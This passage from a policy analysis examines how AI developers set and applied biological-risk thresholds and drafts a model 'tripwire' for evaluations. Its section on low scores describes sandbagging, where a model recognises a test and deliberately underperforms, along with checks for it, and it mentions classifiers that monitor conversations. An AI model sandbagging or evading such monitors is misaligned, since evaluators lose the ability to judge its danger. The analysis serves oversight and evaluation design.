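| Someone releases a much better design tool, or data that makes one possible | The chance of completing the design stage | Lower, mainly for expert teams |
| An automated laboratory completes a complex project without skilled staff | The skill that customers and staff still need | Lower |

Ginkgo's launch would have been a reason for a review under the first row, but not necessarily for moving the tripwire. The developer would have compared the catalogue with its list of bottlenecks and might have concluded that the services affected none of them. It could then have recorded which additions to the catalogue would change that conclusion.

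A review also has to cover models already in use. If a developer measured an uplift of 1.5× and released the model under a 2× tripwire, that result would exceed the limit once the tripwire fell to 1.17×, and the developer would know it had to act, with no need for a new test. It could add safeguards to a model it runs on its own computers, but not to one that people had already downloaded. Before releasing a downloadable model, it should therefore set the tripwire for the laboratory services it expects to be available while people are using the model.

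## What did developers do when results came near their thresholds?

Since May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each tested models that came close to one of their biology thresholds. All three added or kept safeguards and released the models. They usually applied the safeguards because they could no longer make a good case that the model was safe without them, and rarely because a score had crossed a cutoff set in advance.

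### Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2, the ordinary level, included training a model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and theft. A model reached the ASL-3 biology threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic checked both models against a set of cutoffs.

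| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with novices | Uplift of 2.8× or less is acceptable | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the ability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| 33 questions on weapons knowledge | Match or beat experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
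| LAB-Bench, four tasks | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Approached on three |

Opus 4's results were mixed. It was on the acceptable side of the line in the planning trial and well short of it on the knowledge questions. On one virology task, its best of five attempts was above the line that was supposed to rule the ability in. It also beat the average virologist, but so did Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2. Anthropic published no rule for combining the results, so whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold depended on whether one rule-in result was enough or every test had to show the same thing.

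Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action" because it could not clearly rule out the danger. Some of the more worrying evidence came from expert red-teaming, which had no fixed threshold. Several outside partners reported that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, though the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

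Sonnet 4's scores on both virology tasks fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation. The planning trial and the red-teaming could count as that evaluation, but the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. Anthropic planned more testing but said it did not expect the results to change its decision, and it released the model under ASL-2. Anthropic's discretion therefore led to less caution for Sonnet 4, though it had led to more for the other model.

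The procedure had some protection against wishful thinking. One Anthropic team wrote a report on the model's abilities, using the highest score from any version tested during training, and a separate team criticised the report. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer then decided. Anthropic kept some of the thresholds and results private because they were sensitive, but shared its full assessment with outside testing partners.

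### Did the policy require the safeguards?

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the decision in two ways that are hard to reconcile. According to its summary of the policy, Anthropic must use stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Under that rule, Anthropic's failure to rule out the danger was enough to require the safeguards. But the announcement also says that the policy "allows" the company to err on the side of caution, which would make the safeguards optional.

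Anthropic's policy allowed it to release a model under ASL-2 if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, but the lines set for the tests did not define how far that was. The company could therefore have called 2.53× sufficiently far from 5×, or said that any score above a rule-in line was too close.

When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it warned that later models might need ASL-3, so it had time to build and test the safeguards before Opus 4 was ready. The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow class of dangerous help. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights.

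The action was less definite than the label suggests. Earlier that month, Anthropic had amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Before the change, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amendment therefore reduced what the standard required shortly before Anthropic had to meet it. The earlier goal may have been unrealistic, but the change came so close to the decision that it is hard to tell whether Anthropic was correcting the goal or excusing itself from meeting it.

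Until April 2026, the classifiers also did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where paid workers help to improve the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. These workers were not anonymous members of the public, so the figures greatly overstate the number of opportunities for misuse. Still, for eleven months Anthropic had taken the promised action for most users but not for these workers.

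### Staying below the expert threshold

Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 was below its next threshold, which concerned help to state weapons programmes. It concluded that the model was still far below that threshold, but the cutoffs it used for this judgement were weaker than those for help to novices.

One test consisted of unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10%, and Opus 4 averaged 45%. Anthropic did not know what score would indicate danger, so it treated a result similar to Sonnet 3.7's 41% as weak evidence of safety. It acknowledged that comparing each model only with the previous one could miss a gradual rise past an important threshold, and it did not treat the test as strong evidence for ruling out dangerous capabilities.

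Anthropic worked with outside partners to set lower and upper thresholds for six other tasks, in computational biology. All the models scored clearly below the lower threshold on four tasks, but a substantial share of attempts scored above it on the other two. Anthropic discounted some high scores because the models had found answers in published work or remembered them from training, rather than doing the original analysis the test was meant to measure. This objection is reasonable, but Anthropic raised it after seeing the results.

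By November 2025, Anthropic was adding a caveat to its conclusion. A blog post, *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), quotes the company's finding that Opus 4.5 did not cross the expert threshold, followed immediately by "However". In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons, and rated the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

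In the same document, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible, with ASL-3 protections in place. It considered novel weapons the riskier category, but the only mitigation it listed for them was continued monitoring of the models' capabilities. It mentioned classifiers as a possibility for later. Its existing classifiers may already have blocked some of the relevant requests, but Anthropic did not count them as a defence against novel weapons.

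In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought the process behind the decision was "breaking down". He did not expect that process to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped fixed safeguards for each future capability level. Anthropic said the preset levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not a strong argument that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long wet-lab trial to settle the question, but the results remained ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such trials finished.

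Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity." It said it also made the change because governments had moved slowly on AI safety and because one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for higher levels alone. It cited a RAND report that described its own strongest security standard, meant to resist the most capable state attackers, as currently not possible.

Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed tripwires in 2024, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says he was wrong to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act. He writes that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

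He also argues that rigid commitments can do harm. A commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company has predicted the future correctly, but after a bad prediction, staff may spend their time following the letter of a rule that does little for safety, and may come to resent safety work as a whole. He accepts that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but thinks critics underestimate the harm of being bound to a mistake.

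Karnofsky's best example of success complicates this argument. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into giving dangerous help. The work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without something very like that policy. It set a fairly definite requirement that the company would have been embarrassed to miss. He is less certain that the result was worth so much effort, and says preparation for the next level lacked the same urgency because its goals were daunting and abstract.

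Karnofsky also reports that the old policy put distorting pressure on risk assessment as the higher levels approached. The wording of the trigger may explain why. If Anthropic had to add safeguards whenever it could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, then as doubt about the expert threshold grew, it would eventually have had to meet a standard it considered unachievable. It would then have had to stop, break the rule or conclude that the model was far enough below the threshold after all. Version 3.0 dropped the obligation, so Anthropic no longer faces that choice.

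Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls nonbinding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in its governance, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. The company has thus partly replaced fixed thresholds with people who can challenge its reasoning. Anthropic admits that this flexibility has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

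The company did keep one simpler advance commitment, though it concerned AI research rather than biology. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a report on sabotage risk for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The trigger required only a comparison between two models, and the promised action was easy to carry out.

### CB-1 treated as reached, CB-2 not

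Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy. According to *Section 2*, the company put less weight on ruling abilities in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk. It thought the model had probably crossed CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons. In 2025 it had said only that it could not rule out the equivalent ability in Opus 4.

Anthropic has since "treated" its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, which commits it to the safeguards even though it does not claim that anyone has proved the danger. The protections it adopted provisionally in May 2025 have in effect become permanent. Anthropic had said that it might remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but no test has been able to show that, including Hong and colleagues' wet-lab study, whose null result was too imprecise.

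Anthropic has reached the same verdict each time for CB-2, the expert threshold, and some of these verdicts depend on comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 in biology, and thought Opus 4.8 without safeguards would match or exceed Opus 4.7.

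Comparing a new model with the most capable one already assessed is efficient, and small improvements cannot accumulate unnoticed because the reference model stays the same until a new model surpasses it. But if Anthropic was wrong about the reference model, it will also be wrong about the weaker models judged against it.

Claude Mythos 5 advanced the frontier in June 2026, so Anthropic could not rely on a comparison with existing models. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the model's documentation, records that Anthropic judged it to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic added protections even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold.

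Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had revised CB-2 so that a model had to replace a world-leading specialist, not just "significantly help". Under the old wording, Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 would have come close to an admission that the model had crossed the threshold. The main remaining question would have been whether the resulting weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic had a good reason for the revision, but it changed how people would interpret the next result.

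Anthropic later treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and gave the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same biological protections as Opus 5. Anthropic said the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 offered limited help to people who could not otherwise develop weapons, but noted that this assessment was uncertain.

In an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR agreed from the public evidence that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but objected to how Anthropic had reached that view. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. On one automated design task, MCNAIR estimated that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the non-public evidence on chemical and biological risks, although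 it had given outsiders an early version of the model to test for other risks.

### OpenAI's High classification

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, two months after Anthropic, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe biological harm, and was activating the safeguards as a precaution. It gave the same reason for treating GPT-5 as High.

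OpenAI has not returned to classifying its new models below High. Marshall and colleagues report that it kept GPT-5.5 at High, and it did the same for the GPT-5.6 models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6. Astra's high scores had no effect because the safeguards were already a condition of release. Low scores on all four of OpenAI's tests would have been more informative, since they might have given the company a reason to reconsider the classification.

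Models with the High label also have different levels of protection. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused about a third as many risky questions as Astra in the same test, but OpenAI limited it to approved organisations. OpenAI therefore relied less on refusals and more on vetting these customers. Whether that was safe depends on how well it vets them, which the label doesn't show.

OpenAI has published less about how it would decide that a model is Critical in biology. Its thresholds for that level, which Astra did not reach, are still preliminary. It has not said that it would treat a model as Critical just because it could not rule the ability out, as it did for High. That precaution would be far more disruptive at the Critical level, because it would mean halting development.

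### Google's alert threshold

Google has come closest to using a warning level as designed. Marshall and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but stayed below the critical level. Google deployed precautionary mitigations for that model and again for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it also placed below the critical level.

The company therefore had mitigations in place before it believed either model was dangerous. Unlike Anthropic with Opus 4, it could act without first deciding whether a model might have crossed the main threshold.

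Outsiders cannot tell how well the alert worked because its number is not published. Google could have made the same statement about Gemini 3 Pro whether the model was just above the alert or just below the critical level. Google can also raise the alert afterwards, so readers need to know whether it uses the same alert threshold for the next model.

### Developers with thinner rules

xAI gives no number for its biology thresholds in the Grok 4.6 model card, so readers cannot tell what score would have changed the company's conclusion about the model.

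In 2025, Anthropic treated a failure to rule out danger as a reason for safeguards. Reflection AI also could not rule out that Beam would materially help novices, but it judged Beam against similar models that people could already download, and rated it Limited. That rating would have been hard to reconcile with a rule like Anthropic's.

Written safety policies are a poor guide to how companies respond to ambiguous results, because companies with similar policies can behave very differently. Anterola and colleagues cite a review of twelve companies' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

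### Caution or discretion?

The next table asks whether someone who knew only the company's published line and the result could have predicted the decision.

| Case | Line or description | Result | Decision | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Several test lines | Lines disagreed | ASL-3 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The same lines | Middle zone on both virology tasks | ASL-2 | No |
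| ChatGPT agent | Description of High | No definitive evidence | Treated as High | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold, number unpublished | Reached | Precautionary mitigations | In outline |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Description of CB-2 | "Much less clear" than before | Below CB-2, protections added | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four indicative lines for High | Above three after adjustment | Kept at High | Yes, from earlier models |

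For novices, there is a strong case that this was prudent. When the harm could be very large and the safeguards are affordable, a developer should have them in place until it can rule the danger out. Anthropic says that it implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost. If it had waited for proof, it would still have been waiting in February 2026, while its models continued to improve. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted without confirming that a threshold had been crossed, and accepted costs that a narrow reading of their test results might have let them avoid.

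Safeguards added as a precaution, however, give people outside the company only weak evidence of danger. Suppose a developer adds safeguards whenever it thinks the probability of danger is above 5%. A government that sees the safeguards learns only that the developer's estimate is above 5%, which is unlikely to justify restrictions on a whole industry. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but concluded that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

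The worry about discretion is more serious for CB-2, the threshold that concerns experts. Anthropic kept finding that its models had not crossed CB-2, even as the evidence became less clear. With Opus 4, it had treated doubt as a reason to assume the ability was present, but it did not do so here. One innocent explanation is that the models were below the threshold, which is also MCNAIR's view. Another is that the industry-wide safeguards Anthropic recommends for CB-2 cost much more, so a developer could reasonably require a higher probability of danger before adopting them. But a novel weapon could also do much more harm, which lowers the probability at which those safeguards become worthwhile.

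Commercial pressure would produce the same pattern, because a company would take the precautions it could afford and demand proof before taking the others. Anthropic added protections to Mythos 5 without having to, which counts against that explanation. Anthropic hasn't published what probability of danger it required before acting on CB-2, or whether it chose that figure before it saw the results. An outsider would need to know both to tell which explanation is right.

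## How can a tripwire be written so that it holds?

Developers could use so much discretion because their written rules allowed it. Stelling and colleagues found this problem across the 12 policies they reviewed. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and didn't make clear who would make the final decision. The median policy scored 18% when measured against practices from other high-risk industries. A company that followed the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, so companies could fix much of this by adopting one another's practices.

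### One tripwire, field by field

Suppose a company plans to test a small, cheap model, here called Tern 4. The company would like to offer it without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests to its larger models. (The strongest models already outscore experts on many troubleshooting questions and would probably trip the tripwire below at once.) The company signs the following tripwire before it starts training Tern 4.

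| Field | Entry for Tern 4 | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and actor | People with one or two years of laboratory training, working alone on a known threat | The company tests help for one group and draws conclusions about another |
| Test and version | 200 troubleshooting questions on harmless procedures, version 2, with the marking guide | A later edit to the questions or the marking changes the score |
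| Model configuration | The version meant for release, and a copy without refusal training or filters; the higher score counts | Safeguards make the model look ignorant |
| Tools and effort | Web search and coding tools on, highest reasoning setting, ten runs, at least 150 hours of work on elicitation | Testers try less hard than a determined user would |
| Baseline | 60 people from the threat model's group, with the internet but no AI | The comparison rises with every new model on the market |
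| Metric | Average share of questions answered correctly, counting refusals as correct | The company picks the most convenient statistic afterwards |
| Trigger and uncertainty | The wire trips if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval reaches 45% | A dangerous model slips under the line by luck |
| Action and deadline | Classifiers run for everyone with access, including contractors, from the first day of outside use; an uplift trial starts within 60 days | The company applies the safeguard late, or only to some users |
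| Who decides | The head of safety applies the rule; only the board can waive it, and must publish its reasons within a week | The people who want the release decide whether the wire has tripped |
| Expiry | Six months after the first test; the classifiers stay on until the company adopts a new tripwire | An outdated test governs new models |
| Events that force a review | A leak of the questions, a better elicitation method, a serious incident, a new laboratory service | The danger changes while the rule stays the same |

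The 60 people in the baseline group averaged 48%, with a confidence interval from 45% to 51%, and the company set the trigger at the lower end. People who can already get 48% by searching the internet have little reason to consult a model that scores less. McCaslin and colleagues use similar reasoning in a sample report, where a score below the science undergraduates' 60% counts as strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting, while a higher score only means more testing is needed. But a model with a low average might still do well on the questions that most of the baseline group got wrong, so the company should also score it separately on those.

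With 200 questions, the wire trips at 79 correct answers, or 39.5%, because the model's true score could then plausibly be 45%. This upper-bound rule misses a model with a true score of 45% about one time in 20. If the company looked only at the measured score, the wire would trip at 90 correct answers and miss such a model almost half the time. The upper-bound rule causes more false alarms, though, since a model with a true score of 40% would trip the wire about 59% of the time. A company that wants fewer false alarms can use a longer test, because with 800 questions the tripping point would rise to about 42%.

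The action is fairly modest because a benchmark score is weak evidence of danger. The company may still release Tern 4 after the tripwire is triggered, but only with the classifiers on. The entry mentions contractors because, for eleven months, Anthropic's classifiers did not cover its human-feedback platforms.

Few companies have policies that would support a tripwire's entry on who decides. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

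The expiry entry also covers what happens if nobody writes a replacement. If the tripwire simply lapsed, the company could escape it by waiting. Six months is about as far ahead as McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to forecast for most models. They want each report to estimate how much performance might improve over three to six months as people find better ways to use the model, or over one to two years if anyone can download it.

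The company can check the wording by applying it to invented results before it has a real one.

| Invented result for Tern 4 | Does the wire trip? |
|---|---|
| 76 correct, no refusals | No: the upper bound is about 43.6% |
| 82 correct, no refusals | Yes: the upper bound is about 46.7% |
| 66 correct, 16 refusals | Yes: the refusals bring the count to 82 |
| 70 correct, but the testers had only the filtered version | The company treats it as tripped, because the test was inadequate |

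### Why a low score can mislead

A low score may reflect the testing more than the model. In its work programme, NTI says that poor performance helps rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive to that ability and the testers made an adequate effort to elicit it. A model may do much better with different tools, extra training on the subject or more background information in the prompt. A motivated user has more time to find these improvements than a tester working to a release date.

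Safeguards can also hide what a model is able to do. NTI separates tests of a model's capability from tests of its safeguards, because a blocked answer is evidence that the safeguard works but doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Someone who later bypasses the safeguards or steals the model's weights could use that knowledge.

Testing only a copy without safeguards can understate a model's abilities, because removing the safeguards can damage the model. McCaslin and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation for o1, an earlier model, where the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. Tern 4's tripwire therefore requires testing both versions and uses the higher score.

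A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly (sandbagging). SecureBio describes this as an increasingly relevant source of uncertainty that nobody has conclusively solved. In the earlier easy-test example, a fail lowered the probability of danger from 10% to 0.9%. If one dangerous model in ten recognised the test and failed on purpose, a fail would lower it only to 2.6%. Better questions would not help much, because even if every other dangerous model passed and 60% of safe models still failed, the probability after a fail would be 1.8%. A developer that removes safeguards only when the probability is below 1% would need separate evidence that the model was not sandbagging.

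### How much settings have changed biology scores

Some of the largest differences in scores have come from how refusals are counted. Counting GPT-6 Astra's refusals as correct raised its scores on OpenAI's four High tests by four to almost 27 points. The largest rise, on the test of tacit knowledge, moved its score from well below OpenAI's threshold to well above it.

The three published scores for Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test use different rules for counting refusals and span about seven points. All three are far above OpenAI's threshold, so the differences don't matter there, but they would matter a great deal if the threshold were 60%.

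Other settings have had smaller or less certain effects. Web search raised Astra's score by 2.4 points on one SecureBio test, and repeated error messages seem to have helped the model in Liu and colleagues' robot experiment. NTI warns that setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score and that evaluators do not always report the setting, but it gives no figure for the effect.

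None of these comparisons measures what several more weeks of testers' work would have added. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others in which single elicitation techniques raised models' benchmark scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models. The study was not specific to biology, so it gives only a rough idea of the margin a biology tripwire needs. A developer can get a better estimate by retesting its previous model several months after release with the best methods users have found, and comparing the new score with the original.

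### When a low score should not count

The tripwire should list the conditions that a test has to meet before a low score can release the company from its safeguards. For Tern 4, these could be:

- The testers had both versions of the model and spent the required hours on elicitation.
- Someone read a sample of the wrong answers and found none that resulted from faulty software or marking.
- The model did about as well as its score on harmless biology questions of similar difficulty would predict.
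- A short period of extra training on similar questions did not produce a sudden jump in the score.
- No outside evaluator reported that its access was insufficient.

If Tern 4 fails any condition, the company keeps the classifiers on, as it would if the model had set off the tripwire. Otherwise, a company would benefit from doing the test badly.

The conditions about harmless questions and extra training are meant to catch sandbagging. A model that hides its ability only on dangerous subjects may do oddly well on the harmless questions, and extra training may bring out knowledge it already had. Neither check is conclusive, because a model could underperform on both sets of questions and extra training might teach it something new.

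The condition about access relies on what outside evaluators already do. In its published assessment principles, SecureBio says that it asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, discloses which versions it received, and states in its public report if its access was inadequate. Developers can currently release a model despite such a warning, and the tripwire would prevent that.

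These conditions should cancel only low scores. If a model does well despite poor elicitation, better elicitation would probably raise the score further, so the wire should still trip. If questions have leaked, a model may score high because it has memorised the answers, but the developer should disregard that score only if the model does badly on questions that nobody outside the evaluating organisation has seen.

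### Rules for changing the tripwire

A company should be able to tighten a tripwire at any time, even after a result, because motivated reasoning seldom pushes a company toward extra caution. It should loosen one only before it has results for the model concerned, and it should publish its reasons. Loosening includes raising the trigger, dropping a test, narrowing the group of people in the threat model, weakening the required action and extending the deadline.

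Some changes are hard to classify as tightening or loosening, such as a new test that may be harder in some ways and easier in others. The company can apply the old and new tripwires to its last few models, and treat the change as a loosening if any model trips the old one but not the new one.

Under this rule, Anthropic could not have applied its looser failure threshold for expert trials to Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose results it published alongside the change. The decision on that model would have been the same, but readers would have had less reason to be suspicious.

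"Before results" is hard to define because developers test unfinished versions of a model throughout training, and a team that has seen early scores can guess the final one. The safest rule is to apply a looser tripwire only to models whose training starts after the company publishes the change. But a bad threshold then stays in force for a whole model generation, which is the kind of harm from rigid commitments that Karnofsky warns about.

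Tern 4's tripwire lets the board waive it. If the test turns out to be faulty, the board can say so, publish the evidence and release the model without classifiers. The original rule stays on the record, and outsiders can judge whether the waiver was justified. McCaslin and colleagues also accept that developers may change a preregistered interpretation when new facts emerge, provided they acknowledge the change. But a board that waives the tripwire for every model has in effect abolished it, so the company should also publish a running list of waivers.

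Stelling and colleagues found that some companies have weakened commitments without clear justification. A public record of what changed and why makes it easier for outsiders to tell a sensible correction from an unjustified weakening.

### Secrecy and outside custody

Publishing every detail of a tripwire would help outsiders check it, but the questions might end up in training data, which could ruin the test, and detailed questions could be hazardous in themselves. Publishing the trigger carries less risk and lets outsiders hold the company to it. A company can therefore usually publish every field of the tripwire except the questions and the most sensitive details of the threat model.

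SecureBio's principles show how an evaluator can protect its questions. SecureBio keeps some questions private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. Its tests also contain canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that make a leak easier to detect. Companies may not train on any part of the tests. They receive only overall scores, so they cannot identify individual questions and improve a model's answers to them.

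A small private set of questions can detect only a large leak. Suppose a model scores 60% on 150 shared questions and 40% on 50 private ones. That 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of less than about 16 points could be. The developer and the evaluator should therefore agree beforehand how large a gap would cast doubt on a score.

If the company wants to keep parts of the tripwire private, it can give a dated copy to an outside party before testing. McCaslin and colleagues describe an invented example in which a company shares its conditions with the British and American government institutes that test AI models. The company would move its model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions were met, one of which was an uplift of 30 percentage points among novices. This would be a fairly complete trigger, though they do not say what the company would do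 if the institutes disagreed with its reading.

A company can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document that would change if anyone altered the text. Anyone who later sees the document can check it against the hash to confirm that the text existed when the hash was published. But a company could publish hashes of several tripwires and reveal only the one that suits its result. An outside custodian can prevent this by accepting only one tripwire per model and announcing that it has done so.

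The custodian should also see the results and publish a statement on whether the company followed the rule. Otherwise the company could lodge a strict tripwire and never mention it again. SecureBio would be a plausible custodian, since it controls its own analysis and does not let developers redact unfavourable findings. It accepts payment from some companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses this funding. If SecureBio also built the test, a different custodian could better judge a complaint that the test was faulty.

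### Getting different readers to the same conclusion

STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. To earn full marks on thresholds, a developer must state which scores would indicate that the dangerous ability is present or absent, briefly justify them, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test. Other criteria cover the version of the model, the safeguards that were active, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the human baseline. These criteria correspond closely to the fields in Tern 4's tripwire, so a company that had filled in those fields beforehand would already have much of its report.

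STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests. A developer that chose its threshold after seeing the score can still earn full marks if it discloses this. STREAM advises setting thresholds in advance, and disclosure puts some pressure on developers to do so, but a high STREAM score is not evidence that a tripwire was in place or, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, that the model is safe.

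Even with complete reports, two organisations may draw different conclusions from the same result. NTI's working group plans an exercise to find out why. Evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States will decide what one finding, real or hypothetical, implies for safeguards, deployment and release. The organisers will then try to separate three sources of disagreement: how participants read the evidence, which threat model and kind of deployment they assumed, and what thresholds or decision rules their organisations use.

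Each kind of disagreement about a tripwire has a different remedy. If participants read the evidence differently, the test needs better validation. If they imagined different attackers, the tripwire's threat model is too vague. If they agreed on everything except how much risk to accept, clearer wording will not help, and someone has to defend the choice of threshold.

A company could run a smaller version on its own draft by sending outsiders a table of invented results, like the one for Tern 4, and asking whether each result would trigger the tripwire. The NTI group could not do this for a confidential tripwire, since it uses only public information and will not audit companies' safety policies. The group also plans a shared template for reporting evaluations, with a field for the decision each result is meant to inform.

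### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all require or encourage large developers to write down their thresholds, but none sets a biological threshold itself.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models pass a certain level of training compute. Each must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The law does not require thresholds to be numerical or chosen before a test. But developers must follow their own frameworks, so a company that put Tern 4's tripwire in its framework could break the law by ignoring it. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and say it is unclear what counts as one. The risk of a fine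 gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since vague commitments are harder to violate.

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but the developer must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore loosen a threshold after a bad result, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later. It must also summarise the results of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about them. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, committee amendments to an earlier version of the bill would also have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and what they did about it.

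The law also affects the choice of baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot use this exception just because a competitor's model gives the same help.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Assembly's text of the amended Act, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses almost the same words as SB 53 about thresholds, including the 30 days for justifying a change. Unlike SB 53, it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. A regulator could use that phrase to object to a framework that doesn't specify what result would cross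 a threshold, though nobody yet knows how strictly New York will interpret it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring a tripwire. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must describe and justify their risk tiers, the levels of risk they use to decide whether a model is acceptable, and outline the safeguards they would need at each tier. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be defined in advance, measurable and based on what the model can do, although each company decides how much risk to accept.

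The code requires a company to confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. CSET thinks this prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. The protection is limited, because a company may have had the main test results for some time by that deadline. Tern 4's rule is much stricter because it fixes the tripwire before training starts.

The code is stronger on later changes. Signatories must keep a dated log of how and why they changed their frameworks. They must review a framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner after a serious incident or if the safeguards become less effective. They must also give the EU's AI Office access to the unredacted framework, and to any update, within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office therefore already holds dated copies of signatories' frameworks.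 A company could include its full tripwire, with the trigger and the conditions for an adequate test, in the unredacted version and leave only the sensitive details out of the version it publishes.
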